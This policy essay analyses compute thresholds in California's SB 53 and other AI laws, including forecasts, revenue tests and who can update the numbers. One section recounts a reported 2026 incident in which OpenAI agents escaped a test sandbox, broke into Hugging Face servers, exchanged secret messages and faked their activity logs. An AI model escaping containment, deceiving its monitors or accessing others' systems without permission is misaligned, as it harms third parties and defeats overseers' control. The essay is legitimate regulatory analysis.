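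The totals also depend on what is counted. backslashN reports that McCandlish later confirmed that the figures included post-training and reinforcement learning, as SB 53 requires. That rules out the easiest explanation, that Anthropic had counted only pretraining. It doesn't show how the company treated the computation used to generate synthetic training data or to train an earlier model on which the new one was built. Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI each keep training one underlying model and releasing new versions of it. If so, a version's total depends on whether the count starts at the beginning of training or at the previous release.

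Other developers may need more compute than Anthropic to train a comparable model. McCandlish said that Anthropic could not see its competitors' figures but believed it trained more efficiently than they did. If he is right, more of a rival's models would cross the threshold, and a law based on operations would cover a less efficient company's model while missing an equally capable one from Anthropic.

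### Capability that training compute does not show

The halving times above probably understate recent progress, because most of them describe pre-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls pre-training loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A study that measured only loss would have found almost no progress between them.

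Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg that the shift from conventional to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Simply dividing the numbers in the table by ten would be a mistake, because reasoning models also cost much more to run and the gain varies by task. Still, the estimated gain is as large as several years of progress at the slower rates.

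Reinforcement learning counts towards the legal total, but for a long time it added little. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that developers of most language models once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later stages. Around September 2024, new techniques let developers use much more compute on the later stages. OpenAI found that this brought better returns, but could not yet scale those stages up to the size of its biggest pre-training run. As a result, GPT-5 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year.

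The training total excludes inference compute, which a reasoning model can use to work through a problem at length, try several approaches and check the results before answering. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applies the rule of thumb that using ten times as much inference compute on a task improves the result about as much as training the model with five times as much compute (0.7 orders of magnitude). A model's performance can therefore rise while its training total stays the same.

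Ord thinks this threatens the whole approach of regulating by training compute, which separates dangerous models from harmless ones before anybody uses them. If capability depends partly on how much computation a user pays for, the same model could fall above or below a sensible threshold. Counting inference compute as well would not be a simple fix, because the law would then have to regulate uses as well as models.

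He also describes the argument's limits. Extra inference helps most where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, and much less on other tasks. Many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more computation doesn't help, though developers have been raising these plateaus quickly. OpenAI, for example, showed o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. The extra computation also costs money on every use and reduces how many copies of the model a given number of chips can run at once.

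Part of the case is out of date. Ord wrote when companies were reportedly getting disappointing returns from larger pre-training runs, and Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) likewise cited growing evidence that pre-training might be "hitting a wall". OpenAI's figures for 2026 instead show pre-training loss falling faster than before. But the argument about inference holds even if pre-training hasn't stalled, because extra inference raises performance.

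Distillation also weakens the link between compute and capability, because the smaller model's total does not include the compute used to train the larger one. Two models with identical totals can therefore differ widely in ability if one of them learned from a much stronger model. The halving formula does not account for this either. It describes what a developer can achieve with better methods, whereas a distilled model also benefits from an earlier, larger training run.

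Developers can combine the two processes. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built to play the board game Go. It began with a model that judged moves without searching ahead. DeepMind improved the model's play by having it search through thousands of possible continuations before each move, then trained a new version to predict the results of that search without running it. Repeating the cycle produced an extremely strong player. Each round turned computation used during play into ability that the next version had from the start. How much of that computation counts toward a legal threshold depends on how the law treats training data that a model generates for itself.

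### Does compute still identify the leaders?

Defenders of compute thresholds can reasonably reply that, at any one time, the developers with the most compute still tend to have the best models, and that better methods may even strengthen this tendency. Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in language modelling to greater scale and the rest to algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that the biggest developers gain the most from new algorithms, because some of the most valuable ones work best at large scale. Epoch AI treats GPT-5 as a temporary exception and expected training compute to resume growing with its successor. McCandlish himself still calls compute an important foundation of AI development.

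On this view, a threshold of 10^26 operations still covers the largest models, and more models will exceed it over time. I don't think Anthropic's disclosure contradicts that.

 

But the reply covers only the most capable models, and a law about catastrophic risk also has to account for what happens to capabilities that were recently the most advanced. Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that methods introduced in 2026 are worth about a threefold increase in compute. A new model as capable as Fable 5 would then need about 10^26 operations, right at the threshold, even while Anthropic's next flagship went far above it.

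The other part of the reply is that researchers have to run experiments to find better algorithms, and some improvements show their value only in large models. This would mean that the ability to get more capability from less compute stays with companies that already have a great deal of compute.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this idea on 36 pre-training improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. For each improvement, Barnett estimated the compute used in the original paper's experiments. Among improvements that needed more than a negligible amount, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.4. On that trend, a typical improvement in this group would take around 10^24 operations to develop by 2028.

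However, a quarter of the 36 needed almost no computation, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics. About half would still have been possible if everyone had been limited to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, and to eight modern Nvidia chips at a time. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

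These figures leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing of ideas at scale, so the true totals were higher. They also exclude all post-training and the private research of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. But researchers short of compute would probably have used it more carefully. Large developers get a head start with new methods because finding them takes compute, but once anyone publishes a method, other developers can use it without repeating the experiments that led to it.

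## Can a fixed threshold also come to cover too many models?

A fixed threshold can also come to cover too many models, because large training runs keep getting cheaper. Chips deliver more computation per dollar every year and developers spend more on them, so companies well behind the leaders can eventually cross a threshold that only the leaders could once reach.

Suppose a training run of 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, the same run would cost about $46 million in 2026 and $27 million in 2028. Spending on the largest training run has also roughly tripled each year, and runs have become longer. Together, these trends have multiplied the largest run's compute by about 4.6 a year. A developer that always uses a tenth as much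 compute as the leader would therefore cross any given threshold about 18 months later:

4.6^1.5 ≈ 10

Growth may now be slower. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training compute grew at only that rate, the same developer would cross the threshold about two and a half years after the leader.

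Something like this has already happened at the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about twice that much. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above the threshold and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. Most of the 33 came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, but the list also included models from the Saudi oil company Aramco, the Chinese electronics company Huawei, and the start-ups Mistral and Inflection.

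### Forecasts to 2030

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They fitted their forecast to releases from 2017 to 2023, using Epoch's database of notable models. They modelled how future releases would be distributed across levels of training compute and counted those above each threshold.

Epoch made its own projection a month later. It first estimated the size of the largest training run each year from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then estimated how many notable models developers would release and how far most would be behind the largest. In its "conservative" scenario, investment levels off, and in its "aggressive" one, a single computing cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030.

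The table gives the total number of models above 10^26 operations. Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch's run from its conservative scenario to its aggressive one.

| Date | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 3 to 11 | About 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| End of 2027 | – | About 80 |
| End of 2028 | 81 (45 to 148) | – |
| End of 2029 | – | 235 (61 to 528) |

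For the EU's threshold, Kumar and Manning forecast 165 models by the end of 2028, with an interval of 103 to 306.

They also tried a moving threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with hardly any growth. Epoch AI likewise expects only 11 of the 162 notable models released in 2030 to be within a factor of ten of the largest. By then, 10^26 operations would be an average amount of compute for a notable model. So nearly all the growth in the number of models above the fixed threshold would come from models trained with less than a tenth of the largest run's compute.

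Both forecasts use the same database, so they are not independent, and the database leaves out many less prominent models. Epoch also counts a model and its later versions once if they share an original training run, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, a reasoning model built from V3, count as one. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for each "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, so the number of reports could grow faster than Epoch's count.

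### The count so far

By Epoch's estimates, the first model to cross 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26. Only one other model on Epoch's mid-2025 list had an estimate above the threshold, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and that estimate was speculative. Epoch thought Opus 4 had probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, so it could have been below the threshold.

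More than a year later, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, from mid-2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the earlier trend had continued, the record would have grown more than fourfold by then. Crowell & Moring described the models above the threshold in July 2026 as "only a handful", which also suggests a total below the forecasts for the end of the year.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* goes further, putting the threshold several orders of magnitude above any current training run. This seems to be a mistake, because Grok 3 came out in February 2025 and the article was published after SB 53 became law that September.

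Secrecy may explain part of the gap between the forecasts and the known models. Epoch often has to infer a model's training compute from its test scores. When it tried this on models with known training compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

The other explanation is that developers improved their models with less extra compute than the forecasters expected. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26 supports this for one leading company. Epoch's projection left out algorithmic progress because there was little evidence of how it would affect spending. A company that uses better methods to save compute will have fewer models above the threshold, but one that puts the savings into larger training runs may have just as many as before.

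The forecasts for the end of 2026 therefore look too high, though outsiders cannot count the models accurately enough to be sure. I still expect the number of models above 10^26 to grow, perhaps a few years later than Epoch projected. The number above the EU's threshold of 10^25 has continued to grow. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months.

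### Missing one model while catching another

A threshold can be too high for some models and too low for others at the same time. Imagine two developers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Methods | Five times as efficient as B's | Older |
| Compute needed to match it with B's methods | 3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Above 10^26? | No | Yes |

Model A is more capable, but the state laws cover only model B. A fivefold difference in efficiency is realistic, since it is about the gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4 described earlier.

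Changing the threshold cannot fix both errors, because B used more compute than A, so any threshold that covers A also covers B. At 5 × 10^25 the law would cover both models, and at 3 × 10^26 it would cover neither. This problem arises whenever two developers differ more in efficiency than in compute, which here differs by a factor of about 3.3.

Grok 3, from early 2025, is probably a real case. Epoch estimates that it is above the threshold, while some Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were below it.

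Whether covering model B is a mistake depends on the law's purpose. In SB 53's findings, as reproduced in AGORA's online database (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future. But it added that more legislation might be needed then, so it apparently did not expect an unchanged 10^26 threshold to deal with those models.

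### What the revenue test filters out

SB 53 limits over-coverage with its revenue test. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection first set the cutoff at $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Legislators later raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the committee's analysis of the final version.

A smaller company with a model above 10^26 operations does not need a safety framework. Nor does it have to publish summaries of its risk assessments, send the state regular reports on risks from models it uses internally, or run an anonymous reporting channel for staff. It still has four main duties:

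- With each new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a basic transparency report. This gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.
- It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
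- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models.
- It must not silence or punish employees responsible for safety incidents who report a serious danger.

Over-coverage in California places a fairly small burden on smaller developers. The state's fines apply only to large developers, though an employee of a smaller one can sue over retaliation and recover legal fees. The transparency report should take little work, because a company can include it in the technical description that developers often publish with a new model.

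The revenue test also limits how many companies have the full set of duties, so 200 models above the threshold would not mean 200 such companies. Brookings estimated that five to eight companies were covered in practice. A company needs only one safety framework, however many frontier models it has. But the test doesn't exempt weak models from large companies. If Google uses more than 10^26 operations to train a cheap, unremarkable model in 2029, it would still have to publish risk summaries for that model.

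Revenue is also an imperfect measure of who can afford to comply. The newsletter article *More on SB 53*, from Out of Control, objects that the test uses the whole company's revenue rather than its revenue from AI. Aramco would qualify as a large developer on its oil sales if it trained a model above 10^26 operations. A start-up that trained such a model would not qualify if it had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue jumped from $300 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until 2028.

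The $500 million threshold is also fixed, and SB 53 does not index it to inflation. As prices rise and the AI market grows, more developers will exceed it too.

The EU has no such test, so a small company that crosses its lower threshold must meet all the systemic-risk duties unless it can rebut the presumption. Covering too many models is therefore likely to burden companies more in the EU than in California.

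### Which mistake is worse?

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank article from August 2026, calls over-coverage "a compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. It adds that a law meant for exceptional models becomes less targeted as it covers ordinary ones. Over-coverage also gives regulators more reports to read. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would need either more capacity or a threshold that moves with the technology. Otherwise, officials could overlook an important report among hundreds of routine ones.

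When a threshold misses a potentially dangerous model, the developer does not have to assess the model's risks or report incidents. SB 53 encourages developers to report serious incidents involving models below the threshold, but does not require them to.

As a rough calculation, suppose lowering a threshold would bring in some dangerous models but also 100 harmless ones a year, and compliance costs $1 million for each harmless model. The unnecessary cost is $100 million a year. The change would break even if it prevented one $1 billion disaster every ten years. A property loss of $1 billion is about the smallest that SB 53 counts as catastrophic.

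Those figures are invented, and different ones could easily change the result. California's basic report should cost far less than $1 million, though a full evaluation or independent audit could cost more. A disaster could kill many people or do far more than $1 billion in damage. But SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure and gives the state no power to block a model's release, so covering a dangerous model might not prevent the disaster.

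The revenue test makes a lower threshold easier to defend, because the most expensive duties would still apply only to companies with substantial revenue. Without it, every newly covered developer would have the full set of duties. Anthropic's proposal for a threshold of 10^25 is also limited to large developers, according to IT之家.

Unnecessary coverage is also easier to notice than a missed model. Companies that a law covers unnecessarily know what it costs them and can ask legislators to change it. When a law misses a model, the developer may be the only one who knows, and it has no duty to tell the state how much compute it used; Anthropic's disclosure about its Claude models was voluntary.

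## Why did California's law not cover the 2026 OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. They seem to have been looking for information that would help them do well on the test.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed within days that its own models were responsible. SB 53, which requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, had been in force for about seven months. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a critical safety incident, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

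### Which threshold the state meant

Snow's remark could refer to either of two tests in California's law, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models. At least one of the models must have used more than 10^26 operations in training, and the event must be serious enough to count as a critical safety incident.

He almost certainly meant the seriousness of the event. A spokesperson for his office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every hack involving an AI company, which concerns the kind of incident rather than training compute. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published by the public broadcaster KQED in July, had similarly attributed the gap to the law's focus on death, injury and catastrophic harm, and to an exclusion for certain safety evaluations.

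At the hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met SB 53's thresholds when the law passed. Mission Local took this to be about the severity of incidents, but she could also have meant the compute threshold. If so, she was probably wrong about xAI, since Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3, released seven months before the law passed, took more than 10^26 operations.

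### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares each with what is publicly known about the break-in.

| Kind of incident | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury | No. The agents broke into another company's servers, and there were no reports of injuries |
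| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No. There were no reports of harm on the scale that the law calls catastrophic |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury | Only in part. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there were no reports of injuries |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguably |

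Loss of control is the obvious description of the break-in, but the law's loss-of-control clause applies only when someone is injured, no matter how many companies an agent breaks into.

The deception clause does not require an injury, so it gives the best argument that OpenAI should have reported the break-in. METR, one of the outside groups that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a shared message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring.

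But the clause applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED seems to have read this exclusion too broadly when it reported that it covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking and switched off the filters that normally prevent it, but did not ask the agents to leave the test environment or to mislead OpenAI. The exclusion better fits an earlier test of Anthropic's Mythos model, in which a researcher challenged an early version to break out of an isolated system.

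The requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is a bigger obstacle. SB 53 does not say how to measure that increase, so an official could reasonably have decided on 10 August that the break-in did not meet the requirement. METR's report strengthened the case for applying the clause, but it came out only in late August, after the hearing.

In practice, the developer first judges whether an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The reporting section requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports but gives it no power to demand one. Members of the public can also report such an incident, so Hugging Face could have filed a report, but it would have had to explain why the event qualified.

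### Whether unreleased models were exempt

OpenAI said that the models responsible included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". Being unreleased did not exempt the second model, because SB 53 defines a frontier model by the compute used to train it, whether or not the public can use it. The state's incident form must also include a place to report whether an incident involved internal use of a frontier model, which would be unnecessary if the duty to report began only at release.

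The transparency report requirement depends on whether a model has been released, so the public may know very little about an unreleased model even though its developer must report serious incidents involving it.

The law may also have a small gap for models still in training. A company counts as a frontier developer from the start of a large enough training run, but the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations and the model escapes after 8 × 10^25, the law already covers the developer. But the developer could argue that the model is not yet a frontier model, so there is nothing to report. There is no sign that OpenAI or the state relied on this argument in the Hugging Face case.

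### How much compute the models had used

OpenAI has not published the training compute of the models involved, so outsiders can't say for certain whether they were above 10^26 operations. GPT-5, an earlier model in the same series, was probably close to the threshold. By the estimates discussed earlier, it took about a fifth of the compute of Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26:

5 × 10^26 ÷ 5 = 10^26

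If OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol by training GPT-5 further, the extra training would count towards the model's total compute and could easily have taken it over the threshold. If OpenAI trained the model from scratch with more efficient methods, the total could be lower.

Other evidence suggests that OpenAI had models above the threshold. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, reported that outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, went much further in November 2026 and associated leading frontier models with roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His figure is twice the largest training run known to Epoch AI, and he was arguing against a lower threshold.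 Outsiders had also overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models, so they may have overestimated OpenAI's too.

At least one of the models was therefore probably trained with more than 10^26 operations, and one would have been enough to meet that part of the reporting duty.

The rest of SB 53 applies to OpenAI as long as the company has trained, or begun to train, any frontier model. In September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI may have violated the law when it released its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so. This accusation is about disclosure, so it does not depend on whether the Hugging Face break-in was a critical safety incident.

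### Did the compute threshold keep the break-in out?

McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who disclosed the compute behind the Claude models, said that relying on the 10^26 compute threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation, according to IT之家.

California's review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November, about two weeks before McCandlish's statement. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with advice from four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. Its recommendations, as listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), do not support McCandlish, because none of them proposes a new compute number. The governor's office gives as reasons for acting dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments, and companies'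 efforts to have AI systems build their own successors, known as recursive self-improvement.

The main recommendations are:

- The state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.
- Developers should report more kinds of safety incident and have verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models. The state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
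- The state should have the power to cap recursive self-improvement.

If the legislature took "all AI companies" literally, the compute threshold would no longer decide who had to meet the baseline standards. But the same announcement calls for independent oversight of "powerful AI models", which a law would still have to define.

A comparison with SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, also suggests that the compute threshold was not the main problem. SB 1047 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also required that training had cost more than $100 million, but it defined incidents more broadly. A developer would have had 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model had autonomously done something that no user had requested, even if nobody had been injured. Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local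 he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. The bill's text supports his claim, although nobody can test it and he has an obvious interest in defending his original bill.

If the Office of Emergency Services was right about the incident definition, OpenAI would have had no duty to report a break-in that injured nobody, even if SB 53's threshold had been lowered to 10^25. With a broader definition, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in under the existing 10^26 threshold if one of the models exceeded it.

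McCandlish's explanation is more plausible for his own company, Anthropic. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and SB 53 did not cover those cases either. Since most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, some of its incidents may have failed both tests.

### What an earlier report could have changed

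If the law's definition of a reportable incident had included loss of control without injury, the state might have had a warning before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, and Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website that month. Under the existing 15-day deadline, OpenAI might have had to report these events by mid-June. But the deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so this depends on how soon OpenAI understood what it was seeing.

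The reports are brief: a developer must give the date, a short description of the event, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The public cannot obtain them through a records request, but the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. A report in June would not have stopped OpenAI's testing, but state officials could have started asking questions a month earlier.

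Without such a duty, officials depended on what OpenAI chose to reveal. The company let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine an 18-day period, from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, the researchers agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had responded.

### How OpenAI and California responded

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company's global affairs team called for a stronger version of the law on 21 August 2026. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation to detect whether a model hacked into a computer system or reached confidential data. It also proposed stricter cybersecurity throughout development. Neither proposal would change the compute threshold,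 but the first deals directly with what happened in July.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warned that such rules could protect OpenAI from competition. Large companies can more easily afford the staff, technology and computing power that monitoring requires. OpenAI had made much the same argument to Newsom a year earlier, saying that early-stage teams often could not afford to comply. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary. The legislature could reduce this conflict between competition and protection by using the revenue test to limit the monitoring duty to large frontier developers.

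Newsom's office at first defended SB 53. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". On 18 September, the governor issued an executive order asking state agencies for recommendations by 16 November. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, the recommendations were to cover mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside AI companies, kill switches and broader incident reporting. The order reopened questions the legislature had settled in 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that SB 53's supporters had dropped a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030 to address opponents' concerns.

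The order also directed agencies to speed up the implementation of two new AI auditing laws. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to accept an audit, which is one reason the mandatory testing called for in the November report would be a large change.

Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will have to act on the recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation that month, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

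State senator Josh Becker introduced the first bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December, the opening day of the new legislative session. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had sued OpenAI over the break-in the month before, backed it. The bill would limit the share of computing power that leading developers can devote to recursive self-improvement, and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter.

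Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them. Developers would have to publish monthly reports, checked by independent evaluators, on how they divide computing power between safety work and improving capabilities. Those figures alone would not reveal a break-in, so California would still need to broaden its definition of an incident to learn promptly about the next one.

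Moses notes that California bills ordinarily take effect the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. On the ordinary schedule, a change to the law passed in 2027 would apply from January 2028.

### Drift or a gap from the start?

The gap was in SB 53 from the start. The law had been in effect for only seven months when the break-in happened, which is a very short time for a law to drift. If the same agents had broken into Hugging Face on 1 January 2026, the day the law took effect, the injury requirement would still have excluded the incident.

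The gap in SB 53 could still be an example of drift, even though it was in the law from the beginning. In Hacker's textbook case, the 1974 law always exempted health plans financed directly by employers, but the exemption mattered little until companies rushed to use it. The gap in SB 53 has also become more important because circumstances changed. When the legislature passed the law in September 2025, an AI system breaking into another company on its own was largely a hypothetical danger. By November 2026, the governor's office was counting dozens of escapes.

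The incident definition meets the first two conditions of the four-part test because its wording has not changed and more capable models have made the incidents it excludes more common.

The third condition, a departure from the law's purpose, is more debatable. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature wrote that timely reporting keeps public authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A rule that usually requires a report only after someone is hurt does this badly. The state can reply that legislators chose a narrow list of incidents because they did not want a report on every hack. But an autonomous attack by hundreds of agents is the kind of emerging risk that the findings describe. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also treats evidence about AI risks as one of the law's main products, and urges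 California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

The fourth condition is that people who could update the rule knew of the problem and did not act. This has not been met so far. Legislators heard about the gap on 10 August, and their session ended three weeks later. The governor ordered a review in September, and in November it recommended broader reporting. If the legislature leaves the definition unchanged through 2027, the case for calling this drift will be much stronger.

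The break-in is weak evidence that the fixed compute threshold has led to policy drift, because nobody has shown that the threshold changed the outcome, though it could in a future incident. If California broadened the incident definition but kept the threshold at 10^26 operations, a developer whose model had used 6 × 10^25 would still have no duty to report that the model had escaped and attacked another company. Policymakers had heard warnings about such models before SB 53 passed. Newsom wrote in his 2024 veto message that focusing on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". The research group LawAI told the state's expert working group that better algorithms and distillation might make models below a threshold worth covering, and that legislators would probably leave out a way to update the law unless someone championed it.

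## Who has the power to change the number under each law?

In California, New York and Illinois, the 10^26 threshold is part of a statute, so changing it normally takes a new act of the legislature. In the EU, the European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents member states' governments, objects. Two other measures would have let an American agency reset the number, but Governor Newsom vetoed one and President Trump revoked the other.

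The table starts with the most rigid arrangements.

| Law | Who starts a change | Who must approve it | Timetable | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | Legislators | Both houses and the governor | When legislators choose | Definition amended in March 2026, but 10^26 kept |
| Illinois SB 315 | Legislators, with advice from the state's emergency management agency | Both houses and the governor | First advice due 1 January 2029, then yearly | No change |
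| California SB 53 | Legislators, with advice from the Department of Technology | Both houses and the governor | First advice due 1 January 2027, then yearly | No change |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Government Operations Agency | Board of Frontier Models | By 1 January 2027, then yearly | Never became law |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Nobody, but Parliament or the Council can object | Three months to object, which either can extend to six | Still 10^25 |
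| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Commerce Department | Nobody outside the executive branch | Regular updates as needed | A 2024 proposal kept 10^26 |

### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology, the state's IT department, to review three of the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, and to recommend to the legislature whether and how to update them. Under the clause, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are at the frontier themselves, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources.

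The department has to take five factors into account:

1. Similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, regulations or guidance. If a federal law or regulation contains a definition, the department must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow.
2. The views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies.
3. How early a developer can tell whether the law will apply to it, ideally before it trains or deploys a model.
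4. How complicated it is to work out who is covered.
5. Whether people outside the company can verify the answer.

The last three factors favour a simple measure that developers know in advance. Training compute does well on the third and fourth but less well on the fifth, because outsiders overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models until the company corrected them. None of the five factors determines how high the number should be. The department could recommend raising the threshold if too many ordinary models had crossed it, or lowering it if leading models stayed below it.

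The first factor could soon matter more, because members of Congress are working on federal AI bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Representative Lori Trahan released an updated version of one of them, the FRONTIER Act, in November. It would set a federal floor for AI legislation. If Congress enacted its own definition, the department would have to recommend matching it unless that conflicted with SB 53's purposes. The department has no such duty to match the EU's 10^25, because EU law is neither a federal rule nor, strictly speaking, an international standard. It may still consider the EU number as evidence.

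The California Department of Technology collected views through an online form and said it would review only what people submitted there before 1 June 2026. It asked them to leave out confidential or proprietary information and warned that it might publish every response under the sender's name, so a developer could not use the form to tell the state privately how much compute its models had taken. Anthropic made its disclosure six months after the form closed and four weeks before the report was due. The department can still use the disclosure, because the law requires it to assess recent evidence, but it has little time to do so.

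The first report does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. California keeps a register of the reports that agencies owe the legislature, and in August the entry for this one, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing. The entry lists due dates up to 2039 and gives no end date.

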